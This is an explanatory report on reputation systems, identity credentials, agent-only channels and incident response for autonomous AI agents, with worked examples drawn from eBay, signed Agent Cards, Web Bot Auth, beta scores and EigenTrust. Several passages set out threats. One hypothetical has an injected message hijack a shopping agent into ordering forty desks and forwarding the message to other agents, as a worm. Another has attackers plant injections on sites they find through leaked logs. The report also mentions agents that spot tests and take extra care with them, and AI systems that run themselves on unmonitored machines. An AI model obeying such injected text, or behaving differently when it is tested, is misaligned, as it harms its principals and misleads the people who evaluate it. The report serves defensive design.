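# Reputation systems, agent-only channels and incident response for autonomous AI agents

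## Agents, reputations and channels

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that plans and takes actions through software tools, with limited human supervision. Agents book travel, buy goods and data, write and run code, and exchange messages with other agents. Most of the services they use were developed for human customers, who hold one account each and act at human speed. Agents need different arrangements, including reputation systems, channels reserved for agents, and incident response. Reputation systems collect evidence of past conduct and show it to those deciding whether to deal with someone. Incident response means tracing, stopping and repairing the harm when an agent misbehaves.

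Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026), who propose rules and institutions for agents, cite a July 2026 report by the network company Cloudflare that more than half of internet traffic is now non-human and that requests from AI agents have risen by more than 1,700%. Agents account for only part of the non-human traffic, which also includes search crawlers and ordinary scripts.

### Model, instance, operator and principal

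Unlike a chatbot, an agent acts on the world beyond its user, for instance on a flight-booking site. It can also work from loose instructions, which conventional software cannot do. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) draws both distinctions and adds the term "agent instance".

Suppose a three-person firm offers a shopping assistant. The firm rents access to a language model from a large AI company and adds the parts that turn the model into an agent: a memory, a web browser, a payment tool and a program that feeds the results of each step back to the model. A customer asks the assistant to buy her a desk for under £150.

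The *model* is the AI company's trained network, which thousands of other products may be using at the same time. The *agent instance* is the one running copy that serves this customer. It has her address and past orders, along with its own tools and history. Chan and colleagues compare instances to the numbered processes an operating system uses to track running programs. The *operator* is the small firm, which can change the assistant or switch it off. The *principal* is the customer, on whose behalf the instance spends money. If the firm used the assistant to furnish its own office, it would be both operator and principal.

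These distinctions matter when the instance orders forty desks. The AI company may see the text that goes into and out of its model, but not what happens at the furniture shop. The shop sees an order and perhaps a name. The firm can stop the instance, and the customer may owe the money. If the shop banned the model, it would turn away every other buyer whose assistant uses it, even though instances of one model can behave quite differently for different users.

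### What a reputation system does

The best-known reputation system belongs to the auction site eBay. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) describes how it worked in its early years. After a completed auction, buyer and seller could each rate the other +1, 0 or −1 and add a one-line comment. A seller's score was the number of distinct users who had rated the seller positively minus the number who had rated the seller negatively. eBay showed this score on each of the seller's auction pages, where bidders saw it before they bid.

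Such a score informs buyers, who on eBay usually paid before they could inspect the goods. It also deters cheating, because a seller who ships a chipped plate loses some future bidders. This works only if that loss exceeds the gain from cheating. The score also steers trade towards reliable sellers. Without it, buyers who cannot tell good sellers from bad offer a price that suits the average seller. Careful sellers find that price too low and leave, so the market shrinks and the remaining sellers are increasingly the bad ones.

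In *Trust Among Strangers in Internet Transactions*, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2002) examined a large set of eBay records from 1999. Users left feedback more than half the time, although they gained nothing by it. A seller's record predicted her later performance, but the net score that eBay displayed was a much worse predictor than the best one available from the same data. Nearly all ratings were positive, and buyers' and sellers' ratings of each other matched so closely that they seemed to be returning favours and retaliating for complaints. Sellers with better records were more likely to sell their goods, but they got no higher price for the two kinds of item studied.

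Records of this kind leave the cause uncertain, because a seller with a long history may also write better listings and answer questions faster. At least fifteen earlier studies of eBay had given mixed results. Resnick and colleagues therefore ran a randomised experiment with an established dealer in vintage postcards. He prepared matched pairs of lots and sold one of each pair, chosen at random, under his own well-rated name and the other under a new name created for the experiment. Buyers were willing to pay more under the established name, by 8.1% of the selling price. In a smaller experiment, one or two negative ratings made no difference to what buyers would pay a new seller. The 8.1% figure comes from a single postcard dealer and may not apply more widely, but the random assignment makes the experiment good evidence that the record itself, apart from the seller's skill, was worth money.

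The 8.1% is also how much less a seller earns by being unknown. eBay let users register again and start from zero, which allowed *whitewashing*, in which a seller drops an identity with a bad record and returns under a new one. Since buyers cannot tell a disgraced seller from a beginner, they have to put all newcomers at some disadvantage, including the honest ones.

### Where the likeness to a human account ends

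Reputation systems for people rely on facts that designers seldom had to state, such as that an account usually has a single person or firm behind it. With agents, one party can run any number, and an agent can start others to share a task. In a *Sybil attack*, one party gains influence in a system by creating many identities that it controls, which can then vote, rate and vouch for one another. Chan and colleagues give the example of a man who generated music by machine, set up many fake accounts to stream it and defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars. One agent can also have several parties behind it, such as the employee who uses it, the manager who reviews its work and the company that employs them both. Hadfield and colleagues also consider AI systems with no human principal, which might try to run themselves on poorly monitored machines.

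Human accounts are also troublesome to replace. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026), an economic analysis of reputation in agent markets, lists the reasons: platforms keep transaction histories, ask for verified payment cards or business credentials, sometimes check legal identity, and can exclude participants. An agent with no verified person behind it faces few of these obstacles. Its controller can build up good ratings, cheat once on a large job, abandon the name and return under another. Easily created identities therefore help with both whitewashing, where they replace a discredited name, and Sybil attacks, where they act as false witnesses. However, the paper points out that an agent with a new name must also win back its customers, which can take a long time where nobody gives work to strangers.

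A website can treat a visitor who clicks faster than a human could as a probable machine. Chan and colleagues mention this as one way to spot agents, given how unreliable CAPTCHAs are (the puzzles meant to keep programs out). Speed also matters for ratings, which take time to collect. An eBay buyer rated the seller only after the parcel had arrived or failed to arrive, so an agent that closes a thousand sales in an hour could be gone before the first complaint. Hadfield and colleagues want identifiers that work for agents lasting 20 milliseconds as well as for agents lasting 20 years, but an agent that lasts only 20 milliseconds will never build up a record of its own.

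The most easily overlooked assumption behind ratings is that past behaviour predicts future behaviour. Someone who packed parcels carefully last year will probably do so this year, but an agent's operator can swap the underlying model overnight and keep the name and the score. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026), a design for open networks of agents, raises this objection to EigenTrust and PowerTrust, two established methods that combine peers' ratings of one another into a network-wide score. Both assume fairly stable identities, and neither handles replaced code, agents that evolve, or behaviour that varies by subject. Hadfield and colleagues note that agents can also split into separate versions, run as identical copies or merge with other agents, and it is unclear which of two copies should inherit the original's reputation. Even an unaltered agent can temporarily behave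 differently because of *prompt injection*, text placed where an agent will read it and written to make the agent follow someone else's instructions.

These problems are not wholly new. People already sell accounts and share passwords, and Gatta and colleagues say their analysis applies to any market in which participants can easily replace their identities. Agents make this weakness easier to exploit because software can now create false identities, run them and coordinate what they do.

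### Two kinds of channel

An *agent-only channel* is any digital route meant for agents and not for people. The term covers two rather different things.

An *agent entrance*, which Chan and colleagues call an "agent channel", is a separate interface to an existing service that only agents use. The furniture shop might keep its website for people and give agents a plain interface that returns desks, prices and delivery dates as structured data. The shop could then count agents' orders separately, set special rules for them, such as a cancellation period, and close the entrance in an emergency while people kept shopping. Structured data would also leave fewer places to hide a prompt injection than a web page, which can carry instructions that no human visitor would notice. A product description could still contain a malicious sentence.

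Agent-only channels appeal to operators because their agents make fewer navigation errors, face shorter delays and get higher request limits. Some of these advantages may not last. Chan and colleagues warned in 2025 that agents might soon handle human interfaces well enough to have little reason to use a separate channel, and argued that services should therefore encourage its use early.

An *agent-to-agent channel* is a messaging system or forum that agents use to communicate with each other. It may be a private link between two companies' purchasing agents or a public forum such as Moltbook, a social network for agents. Agents can use it to warn each other of a security flaw, divide up a joint project, or agree on how to handle confidential information before they exchange any. Human messaging services suit agents poorly, partly because registration may require something an agent lacks,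 such as access to a phone number for a Gmail account. Openness makes an agent-to-agent channel useful but also exposes it to spam, scams and worms, which here are messages that hijack one agent and make it send the same message to others.

Many of the terms used in building these channels come from three open standards. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* presents it as one common method that replaces custom connections for each data source. Agent2Agent (A2A) connects an agent to other agents. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), each agent publishes a card describing what it can do and how to reach it, and other agents read the card and delegate tasks. The third standard, x402, builds payment into a web request. According to Cloudflare's *x402*, the server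 answers a request with the code 402, "Payment Required", and payment instructions, and the client's software pays without needing an account.

The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* summarises the division of labour as MCP for tools and A2A for agents. Large companies back these efforts. More than 150 organisations support A2A, and the body that now oversees x402 had 40 members, including Visa, Mastercard and Google, when the Linux Foundation (2026) announced its launch.

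An agent is not trustworthy just because it uses a widely supported standard. A2A has included signed cards since March 2026. A signature lets the reader check who issued a card, but not whether the agent does good work. Marketplaces have usually attached ratings to accounts. When payment requires no account, there may be only a wallet address to rate, and its owner can get another.

### Attribution, interaction and response

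Chan and colleagues assign three functions to the infrastructure around agents. *Attribution* ties actions and properties to particular agents, users or other parties. It uses identity binding (linking an agent or its actions to a verified person or organisation, not necessarily in public), certificates about how an agent works, and *agent IDs*, which are unique, hard-to-forge identifiers for agent instances. *Interaction* means shaping how agents deal with others. It includes both kinds of channel, systems that let a person review and block an agent's actions, and devices such as escrow that hold parties to an agreement. *Response* means detecting and remedying harm through incident reports and *rollback*, which voids or reverses an agent's action.

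Chan and colleagues compare all this to traffic lights and speed cameras, which make roads safer in a way that driver training alone cannot. Their catalogue is a list of research directions, and when they wrote it, many entries had only precursors designed for humans. It is therefore better evidence of what the parts are for than of how well they work. The catalogue has no entry for reputation systems, though one of its open questions is whether agent IDs would need a review system alongside them. Yet a reputation draws on all three functions: attribution determines whose record it is, channels provide interactions to judge and a place to refuse access to agents with bad records, and incident response helps establish which complaints are true.

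Responding to an incident on an agent channel depends partly on how agents are identified. Suppose a stranger's agent had messaged the shopping assistant over an agent-to-agent channel, telling it to order the forty desks and forward the message to every agent it knew. The channel's administrators could delete the message, but they would need IDs that work across services to find the agents that passed it on, including any sub-agents. An ordinary access token is not enough, because it identifies an agent to only one service and does not link a sub-agent to the agent that started it.

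The furniture shop can close its agent-only channel, but this stops only the agents that use it, and those on the public website can keep ordering. The channel also makes IDs practical, because a shop can require them from agents there but could hardly require them from every conventional program that contacts its site.

The customer wants thirty-nine desks cancelled. The shop may agree only if someone it trusts can confirm that an injected message caused the order. If cancellation is too easy, the firm and its customers have less reason to watch their agents, since the shop bears the cost of their carelessness. Chan and colleagues suggest insurance with deductibles as a remedy. A reputation system that counted cancelled orders against the firm would also give it more reason to watch its agents.

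Somebody also has to report the incident, but a complaint about an anonymous agent gives an investigator little to work with. Hadfield and colleagues observe that the July 2026 cyberattack on the AI platform Hugging Face could be traced to OpenAI's agents, but if a malicious operator covered his tracks, the victims might have nobody to pursue. Anonymous complainants can also overwhelm a reporting system with false reports. Identity binding could help with both problems.

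If the complaint about the desks proves true, it should lower somebody's reputation. The candidates are the stranger's agent and whoever runs it, the hijacked instance, the three-person firm that sold the assistant, and the AI company whose model followed instructions in a message from a stranger.

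## What a reputation should be attached to

Before collecting any ratings, the designer of a reputation system for agents has to decide what the ratings attach to. eBay attached them to accounts, and an account usually belonged to one seller for years. But an agent's account, software, operator and underlying model can each change while the others stay the same.

A reputation could be attached to the cryptographic key or account the agent uses, the agent instance, the *configuration* (the model version together with its instructions and tools), the operator, or the company that developed the model. The record should predict conduct, be impossible for a wrongdoer to escape, and not harm anyone uninvolved, but none of these five options meets all three criteria.

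### Five possible bearers

A cryptographic key is a secret number that software uses to sign messages, and anyone can check the signature against a matching public number. Keys and accounts are the easiest things to attach a reputation to, because the system needs no other information about the agent. The record predicts conduct only while the same people and software use the key. A culprit can escape a bad record by making a new key, which takes almost no effort.

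People get blamed unfairly when someone else uses their key or password. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026) reports that users in many industries give agents their own passwords and session cookies. It describes insurance companies whose agents decided claims while logged in as human adjusters. In such cases, the agent's mistakes go on the adjuster's record. This evidence is what specialists in login systems say they have seen, and the response gives no figure for how common the practice is.

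A reputation attached to an instance covers one running copy of an agent. It is most informative when memory shapes the work, as with an assistant that has spent a year learning one customer's bookkeeping. Most instances do too few jobs to build up much of a record, and an operator can escape a bad record by stopping the instance and starting another. If an instance obeys a malicious message that would have fooled every copy, only that instance's record suffers, and its user is left with a discredited assistant.

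The configuration (the model, instructions and tools) is the best guide to how well the software will do a job, since the same configuration will tend to treat similar jobs alike. Operators can escape a bad record by rewording an instruction and claiming to have a new product, so somebody has to decide how large a change wipes the record. They can also secretly change the software while keeping a good record. A careful operator may suffer because another firm used the same off-the-shelf configuration for work it wasn't suited to.

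An operator's record predicts how carefully the firm will choose and supervise its models, and whether it will refund customers. The record is a weaker guide to the firm's new products. A verified company can't easily escape its record, though its owners can dissolve it and found another. The operator may take unfair blame when a customer gave the agent reckless instructions. But penalties work only on someone who can change the agent or pay for the harm, and the operator can usually do both.

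The model's developer is the least able to escape a bad record, and that record may reveal weaknesses common to everything built on the model, such as a tendency to obey injected text. But the record predicts little about any particular job, because agents built on the same model can behave very differently. The OpenID Foundation group notes that current systems have no standard way to represent such differences. A bad mark against the developer also affects thousands of operators who did nothing wrong.

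### One agent moved, copied and sold

Suppose an accounting firm runs an agent that reconciles invoices for other businesses. The agent has done 500 jobs under one key without a complaint. In March the firm switches the agent to a different developer's model. In April the firm makes 40 copies of the agent. In June it sells all 41 agents, along with the key, to a stranger.

| Bearer of the record | March: new model | April: 40 copies | June: sale |
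|---|---|---|---|
| Key or account | Keeps the 500 jobs | Copies using the old key share the 500; copies with new keys start at zero | Buyer gets the 500 with the key |
| Instance | Starts at zero | Original keeps what it has earned since March; each copy starts at zero | Record moves with each running copy |
| Configuration | Starts at zero | All 41 add to one record | Record continues until the buyer changes something |
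| Operator | Keeps the 500 | All 41 work under the 500 | Seller keeps the 500; buyer brings its own record |
| Developer | Old developer keeps the 500; new developer's record applies | No change | No change |

The instance starts at zero in March because Chan and colleagues define an instance partly by its underlying model. Under a looser definition based on memory and history, it would keep the 500.

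Attaching the reputation to the key gives the worst result. By June a stranger is running 41 agents on a model that did none of the 500 jobs, yet customers see a perfect record. Some registries make such transfers easy. ERC-8004, for example, turns an agent's identity into a token that its owner can sell. A record attached to the operator handles the sale correctly, but in March it lets an untested model benefit from earlier work. A record attached to the configuration reflects the change of model but discards too much, because the firm kept its instructions and checks, which may have produced much of the good work.

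A designer can avoid part of this by keeping two records. Customers would use the configuration's record to forecast the quality of the next job, and penalties would go on the operator's record. A new configuration could start with some reputation if the operator's earlier launches had gone well. Instance IDs would show which copy did which job. Hadfield and colleagues want IDs to track an agent's genealogy, which here would mean linking each of the 40 copies to the original.

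*Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* describes a design of this general kind that ties together the responsible user, the agent's code and an accountable identity on a blockchain. The evidence for it is still thin. Its developers measured how much work the proofs add in a prototype and simulated the reputation system, but left the running costs on a blockchain and the threshold for punishment to future research.

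### Errors shared by copies

A configuration's record grows quickly when many copies add to it. If an agent completes 500 jobs without failure, a standard statistical rule puts its failure rate, with 95% confidence, below about 3 in 500, or 0.6%. If 41 copies each do the same, the total is 20,500 jobs and the limit falls to about 0.015%. No human bookkeeper could build such a record in a lifetime. The calculation assumes that the jobs are independent, that customers notice failures, and that future jobs resemble past ones.

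The last assumption is the dangerous one. If 41 unrelated bookkeepers each have a 1% chance of making a serious error in a given week, they will average 0.41 errors a week and hardly ever make more than three in the same week. If they are instead 41 copies of one bookkeeper, with the same blind spot, and each week there is a 1% chance that a new kind of invoice exposes it in all of them, the average is still 0.41. But nothing goes wrong in about 99 weeks out of 100, and in the remaining week all 41 fail together. Until then, their spotless record attracts more customers, who will all be exposed to the same failure.

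Shared errors also make a second opinion less useful, since a second copy is likely to miss what the first one missed. An attacker can hire one copy, find a message that fools it, and then send that message to the rest. Real copies have different memories and users, so their errors will overlap less than these invented figures assume. A reputation system could still warn customers by showing how many kinds of job a score is based on and how many of the available agents share a configuration.

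### Identity binding

An operator's record is only as reliable as the proof of who the operator is. Chan and colleagues divide identity binding into authenticating a person or company and then linking that identity to an agent or its actions.

Much of the authentication already exists. Banks have to verify their customers, and many websites let users sign in through a Google account, although some logins establish only a pseudonym. When Chan and colleagues wrote in 2025, nothing comparable existed for agents dealing directly with each other or for other parties who might be accountable for an agent, such as an insurer.

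Linking an agent's output to a name is harder. An operator can attach the name as metadata or a watermark, but other people can strip metadata and may be able to remove a watermark. A trusted intermediary could instead hold the name and disclose it when there is good cause, as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

Hadfield and colleagues describe a version of this that participants designed at a workshop in August 2026. An agent registers with a third party, which ties the agent to a responsible person or company and issues a pseudonymous identifier, like a car's number plate. Someone dealing with the agent could ignore the identifier, confirm that it exists, or ask the registry for parts of the agent's profile. The profile would include a "bill of materials" listing the models the agent uses, those models' evaluations and the agent's provider. It would also cover the principal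 and what the agent is authorized to do. The proposal needs no new law, and Hadfield and colleagues think companies could start on it with existing standards.

The identifiers are "pairwise", which in existing login standards means that each service receives a different identifier for the same user, so services cannot match their records about that user. If agents' identifiers worked this way, two customers could not tell that they had hired the same agent, and only the registry could combine their ratings.

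Current practice is well behind these plans. The OpenID Foundation group's main recommendation is to give agents their own credentials, linked to both the agent software and the party it works for. The group also wants agents' access tokens to expire within minutes in most cases, but its members had found tokens with four-month lifetimes in live systems.

### Certification and agent IDs

Keeping a record for a configuration requires proof that the software is what its operator claims. Chan and colleagues use "certification" to mean the tools for making, checking and revoking such claims. A certificate might list the tools an agent can reach, state how much it may do without human approval, or confirm that it deletes confidential data after use. If customers preferred certified agents, developers would have a reason to build agents that qualify.

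Certificates should cover only what someone can verify. An auditor can inspect an agent's list of tools, but may not be able to say anything useful about whether the agent will ever break a safety rule. Claims about behaviour also become less reliable the longer an agent runs. Customers who can test the work itself, as with computer code, may not need a certificate.

An agent ID can keep this information together, because it can carry certificates and a link to a verified identity. Chan and colleagues compare it to the tail number on an aircraft. But the OpenID Foundation group reported in March 2026 that agents often have no identifier that outsiders can look up. Security teams fall back on lists of approved agents that they maintain by hand.

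### Signed Agent Cards

A2A's Agent Cards are one place where working software already uses signatures. According to AG2's *Card Signing*, the manual for a toolkit for building agents, a client fetches the card before it has any reason to trust the other agent, and relies on the card alone to learn where to send requests and how to log in. Someone who altered the card in transit could redirect the requests to another machine or remove the login requirement.

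To sign a card, the publisher puts its text into a standard form, so that differences in spacing or order do not matter, and signs the result. The client puts the card it received into the same form, fetches the publisher's public key and checks the signature. The Agentic AI Foundation says that the signature can include the key's address and that A2A's software kits have functions for signing and checking.

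But an impostor can sign a false card with his own key and supply the key's address, and the check will succeed. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a guide from the software vendor API7, points out that clients therefore need a policy on whose keys to accept. Under A2A 1.0, signing is optional and clients "should" verify any signature they find. In AG2's toolkit, both signing and checking are off unless a developer turns them on.

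Even a correctly signed card will not show that the accounting firm changed its model in March. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets agents work together without disclosing their plans or how their tools work. This protects trade secrets, but it also lets an operator change an agent's configuration without changing its card. A signed card can therefore support a record for its publisher, but a record for a configuration requires further certification.

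### Signed web requests

Ordinary websites usually have no card to read when an agent visits. They have recognised automated visitors by their network address or by the name their software gives, but anyone can copy a name, and many unrelated customers of a cloud company may share its addresses. Web Bot Auth replaces these clues with signatures. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet.

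The agent's provider publishes its public keys at a web address. The agent signs each request and includes that address, and the website receiving the request fetches the keys and checks the signature. The reputation record attaches to the web address, not the key, so the provider can replace its keys regularly without losing its history. If the keys are at a reserved location on a domain such as example.com, whoever runs the domain vouches for them.

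A valid signature proves that somebody with a key published at that address signed the request. Meunier and Major make clear that it does not prove who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless, or whether anyone authorised the request. The protocol is for honest agents that want websites to recognise them. It lets them build up a record but does not stop whitewashing, because an operator can abandon one address and set up another. It also provides no way for websites to share assessments of an agent with each other. If the accounting firm signed all 41 agents' requests with one key, websites would see a single visitor.

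The standard is unfinished. The blog post *web-bot-auth* (March 2026) says the working group aimed to send its specifications to the IETF's leadership by 30 April 2026, but a draft that Meunier and Major issued on 1 September was still with the working group. Companies are already using the standard. The security vendor CHEQ lists Google, Shopify, OpenAI and Amazon among the adopters, and says that Shopify gives signed agents higher request limits. The list comes from a marketing page and does not measure how much agent traffic is signed. Akamai, which delivers and protects other companies' websites, checks signatures for its customers and lets them decide whether to admit, challenge, delay or block a verified visitor.

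### Proof of a person without a name

A *personhood credential* shows that a real person is behind an account or agent without revealing who that person is. An issuer checks that the applicant is a person who has not enrolled before. World ID does this with an iris scan, while other projects use in-person meetings or ask existing members to vouch for newcomers. The holder can then use a zero-knowledge proof to show that she is enrolled. Such a proof is a cryptographic method of proving a statement without disclosing the facts behind it.

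Some systems also generate a code that stays the same for one person at one service but is different at every other service. A marketplace could attach a reputation to that code. If it expelled the person, she could not return under a new name, even though the marketplace would never learn her real name. Of these means of proof, this one most directly addresses whitewashing by individuals.

This kind of credential has obvious gaps. One person can run thousands of agents under a single credential, and can lend or sell it. An iris scan can't verify a company, so an operator such as the accounting firm would need a different kind of proof. A victim who wants compensation also needs the operator's name, which only an intermediary like the one Hadfield and colleagues propose could supply. The existing systems have no common standard, and several are still experiments.

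### Objections and replies

Identity binding reduces anonymity, even when the public never sees the name. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the threat of exposure can discourage whistleblowers and people with unusual ideas, and that a leak could put someone in physical danger. They conclude that some uses of agents should not require binding. Hadfield and colleagues would likewise scale the requirement to the risk, just as people need identification to open a bank account but not to pay in cash. They would have a neutral party hold sensitive records and release them only through legal process after an agent had caused harm.

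Selective disclosure could reduce the problem further. The IETF's *Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), an individual proposal for Agent Cards, uses a format in which the issuer signs a scrambled fingerprint of each fact. The agent reveals only the facts a customer needs, and the customer checks them against the fingerprints. An agent could, for example, prove it has insurance without disclosing its owner. These replies are convincing for a single transaction but less so for a reputation, because a long history of jobs can itself identify the person behind the agent.

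Thieves can steal IDs, and a good record makes an ID more worth stealing. The thief benefits from the owner's reputation, and the owner gets the complaints about what the thief does. The OpenID Foundation group recommends keeping credentials in protected hardware and making them expire quickly. Web Bot Auth has no means of revoking a key. The provider can only delete a stolen key from its published list, and each website will keep accepting the key until the site refreshes its saved copy of the list. In Meunier and Major's example, that could take a day.

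Someone who observes a signed request may be able to reuse it. If the signature covers only the website's name and the address of the keys, it will work for any page on that site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours, and according to *web-bot-auth*, Cloudflare recommends about a minute.

IDs can also help attackers choose their victims. A leaked log might show which agents handle large payments and which websites they visit regularly, and an attacker could then plant a prompt injection on one of those sites. Operators can limit the damage by logging less and by using different identifiers with different customers. Meunier and Major advise against using the same long-lived identifier everywhere unless it is strictly necessary. A reputation that follows an agent from one marketplace to another needs that sort of identifier, or a registry that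 records which identifiers belong to the same agent. A designer has to decide whether portable reputations are worth the exposure. For small jobs, a separate record in each marketplace may well be enough.

Certifiers may not make the checks they claim to make. TRUSTe, now TrustArc, sold privacy certificates to websites and claimed to verify their privacy policies. Chan and colleagues cite Connolly and others (2014), who found that TRUSTe often made no checks. They also cite Edelman (2009), who found that sites with TRUSTe's certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it. Edelman attributes this to adverse selection, since a certificate that is easy to obtain appeals most to companies that visitors would otherwise distrust.

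Chan and colleagues suggest subjecting certifiers to outside oversight and requiring them to publish how they carry out their checks. A marketplace can also repeat Edelman's comparison on its own data. If certified agents draw more complaints than uncertified agents doing similar work, the marketplace should stop showing customers the certificate.

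## Turning evidence about an agent into a score

Once a marketplace has decided whose record to keep, it needs evidence for that record. Suppose the accounting firm's agent reconciles a month of invoices for a bakery. The marketplace could learn how the job went from the bakery's rating, the payment, an independent check of the work, an incident report, or a language model that reads the agent's log. A score condenses this evidence into a number that customers can compare, and the designer has to choose what to leave out.

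### Kinds of evidence

A client rating shows whether the client was satisfied. A bakery knows whether an agent finished its bookkeeping on time, but it may not notice a wrongly matched invoice until its tax return is due, months after it gave the agent five stars. Many clients leave no rating.

Completed payments are harder to invent than ratings, since each one usually costs at least a fee, although an operator can still pay itself through a second account. A payment made in advance is no evidence about the work. A payment is more informative if the marketplace holds the money until the bakery accepts the work. Repeat business would be better evidence still, but there may be little of it. In Resnick and Zeckhauser's eBay records, 89% of buyer-seller pairs dealt with each other only once in five months.

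Independently checked results are the best evidence that the work was correct. A human bookkeeper could redo a random sample of the agent's jobs. The marketplace could also order test jobs, which would give a new agent a record before it had any customers. Consumer Reports once rated online shops by having its staff make test purchases. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, describe this as an exception, because most rating systems did little to establish trust in new merchants. Checks cost money and work best for tasks with a right answer. They are also less informative if the agent can recognise a test and take more care with it.

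Incident records cover rare, serious failures that ratings tend to miss, such as a leak of a bakery's bank details. The number of incidents should be compared with the number of jobs, since three leaks in 300 jobs are far worse than three in 300,000. An agent may have no recorded incidents only because nobody was checking for them.

A language model can assess every job within minutes, but it makes mistakes. It also has access only to the log and the finished work, so it can't check whether the bakery's invoices were genuine.

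### The beta score

The simplest score is the share of jobs that went well. Nine good jobs out of ten and 180 out of 200 both come to 90%, although the longer record is much firmer evidence. Jøsang and Ismail's beta score allows for the difference. For r good outcomes and s bad ones, the score is

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

This is the raw share of good jobs after adding one imaginary good job and one imaginary bad job. The formula assumes that the agent has a fixed but unknown chance of doing a job well, and that every chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely before any evidence arrives. After r good and s bad outcomes, the probabilities of the possible chances of success follow a *beta distribution*, a curve that narrows as evidence accumulates. The score is the average of that distribution. If the assumptions hold, the distribution also gives a range that contains the agent's true chance with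 95% probability.

| Record | Raw share | Beta score | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| No jobs | none | 0.50 | 3% to 98% |
| 9 good of 10 | 90% | 0.83 | 59% to 98% |
| 180 good of 200 | 90% | 0.90 | 85% to 93% |
| 500 good of 500 | 100% | 0.998 | 99.3% to 100% |

The starting value of 0.50 is a convention and can be a poor forecast. Resnick and Zeckhauser estimated that a sale by an eBay newcomer had only a 1.9% chance of drawing a neutral or negative comment. A marketplace that knows the average success rate of its newcomers, m, could use (r + 2m)/(r + s + 2) instead. If m is 0.98, a newcomer would start at 0.98. This is more accurate, but it also gives anyone with a bad record more reason to take a new name.

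Jøsang and Ismail let a customer split a rating between good and bad, so that a half-satisfactory job adds 0.5 to r and 0.5 to s. They also let valuable transactions count for more, which stops many trivial jobs from dominating the record. Their method can also give less weight to reports from unproven raters, and none to reports from a rater with no record. Suppose a customer has found a rater's advice good eight times and never bad, and the rater reports nine good jobs and one bad one. These ten jobs count as only four (3.6 good and 0.4 bad), and the score is 0.77 instead of 0.83.

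The basic model also assumes that an agent's chance of success never changes, a limitation that ElSalamouny et al. (2009) point out. Jøsang and Ismail's remedy is a *forgetting factor* between 0 and 1. The system multiplies the old r and s by this factor before adding each new outcome. With a factor of 1, the system weights all outcomes equally, and with a factor of 0 it counts only the latest.

With a forgetting factor of 0.95, the latest job counts as 1, the one before it as 0.95, the one before that as about 0.90, and so on. These weights never add up to more than 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, however long the record is, so the agent's effective record is at most 20 interactions and its score can't exceed 21/22, or about 0.95. If an agent at that ceiling fails a job, its weighted count of successes, r, falls to 19, its weighted count of failures, s, rises to 1, and its score drops to 0.91. Without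 forgetting, a failure after 500 good jobs would lower the score only from 0.998 to 0.996.

Such a short memory makes it hard to tell a good agent from an excellent one. An agent that fails one job in 100 would average about 0.945, and one that fails one in 1,000 would average 0.954. Making outcomes fade with each job also favours fast agents, because a failure keeps only a tenth of its weight after 45 more jobs, and an agent might finish 45 small jobs in a few minutes. An agent marketplace would do better to make outcomes fade with calendar time and to start a new record when it knows an agent's model has changed.

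### EigenTrust

In a network where agents hire one another, the raters also have reputations, and EigenTrust weights each rating by the rater's reputation. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed the algorithm for file-sharing networks where some members distributed fake or tampered files (*The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*).

Each party i first subtracts its unsatisfactory dealings with party j from its satisfactory ones. It replaces any negative result with zero, then divides by the total for everyone it has dealt with. The resulting values, c_ij, add up to 1 for each rater, so nobody can gain influence by handing out enormous ratings. The system then finds the scores that satisfy

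t = (1 − a)C′t + ap

Here t is the list of scores. C is the table of c values, with one row for each rater, and C′ is the same table with its rows and columns swapped. The list p contains the share of trust assigned to each of a few *pre-trusted* parties, such as the network's founders, whom the designers choose in advance. The constant a, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of trust that goes back to those parties in each round of the calculation.

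Suppose a marketplace runs a pre-trusted agent, P. P has had equally good dealings with two agents, A and B, and each of them trusts only P. With a = 0.2, the equations are:

- A's score = 0.8 × 0.5 × P's score = 0.4 × P's score
- B's score = 0.4 × P's score
- P's score = 0.8 × (A's score + B's score) + 0.2

Substituting the first two into the third gives P's score = 0.64 × P's score + 0.2, so P's score is 0.2/0.36, or 0.56. A and B get 0.22 each.

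A computer reaches the same answer by applying the formula repeatedly. If P starts with all the trust, the scores of P, A and B go from 1, 0 and 0 to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, then to 0.84, 0.08 and 0.08, with smaller swings each time. If a were zero, all the trust would pass back and forth forever between P and the other two agents, A and B. Each score is also the share of time a visitor would spend with that agent if they moved from agent to agent by following recommendations, but jumped back to P one time in five on average.

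The scores are useful only for ranking agents. A's score of 0.22 does not mean A has a 22% chance of doing a job well, because the scores always add up to 1 and so tend to shrink as the network grows. Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that two agents with equal scores may both be excellent or both be mediocre. Replacing negative results with zero also makes an agent that has repeatedly failed a customer look the same as one the customer has never used.

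The method also assumes that parties who supply good files give honest ratings. But an agent could easily do bookkeeping well and still rate other bookkeepers carelessly. Jøsang and Ismail avoid this assumption by keeping a separate record of how good each party's advice has been.

In Kamvar and colleagues' simulation of 1,000 parties, the scores stabilized in fewer than ten rounds. In the secure version, several other parties calculate each party's score and resolve disagreements by majority vote, so no party reports its own. The pre-trusted parties matter most because they limit what a colluding group can gain, provided none of them belongs to the group.

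### One score for everyone or one for each customer

EigenTrust gives every customer the same score for a given agent, whereas a *personal* score depends on who asks. Jøsang and Ismail think reputation is always personal in this sense, because it reflects the experience of particular raters and has no objective version.

The EigenTrust formula can produce a personal score if the customer replaces the pre-trusted party. With A in P's place, the example above gives P 0.44, A 0.38 and B 0.18. B scores slightly lower for A than it did for P because A knows B only through P.

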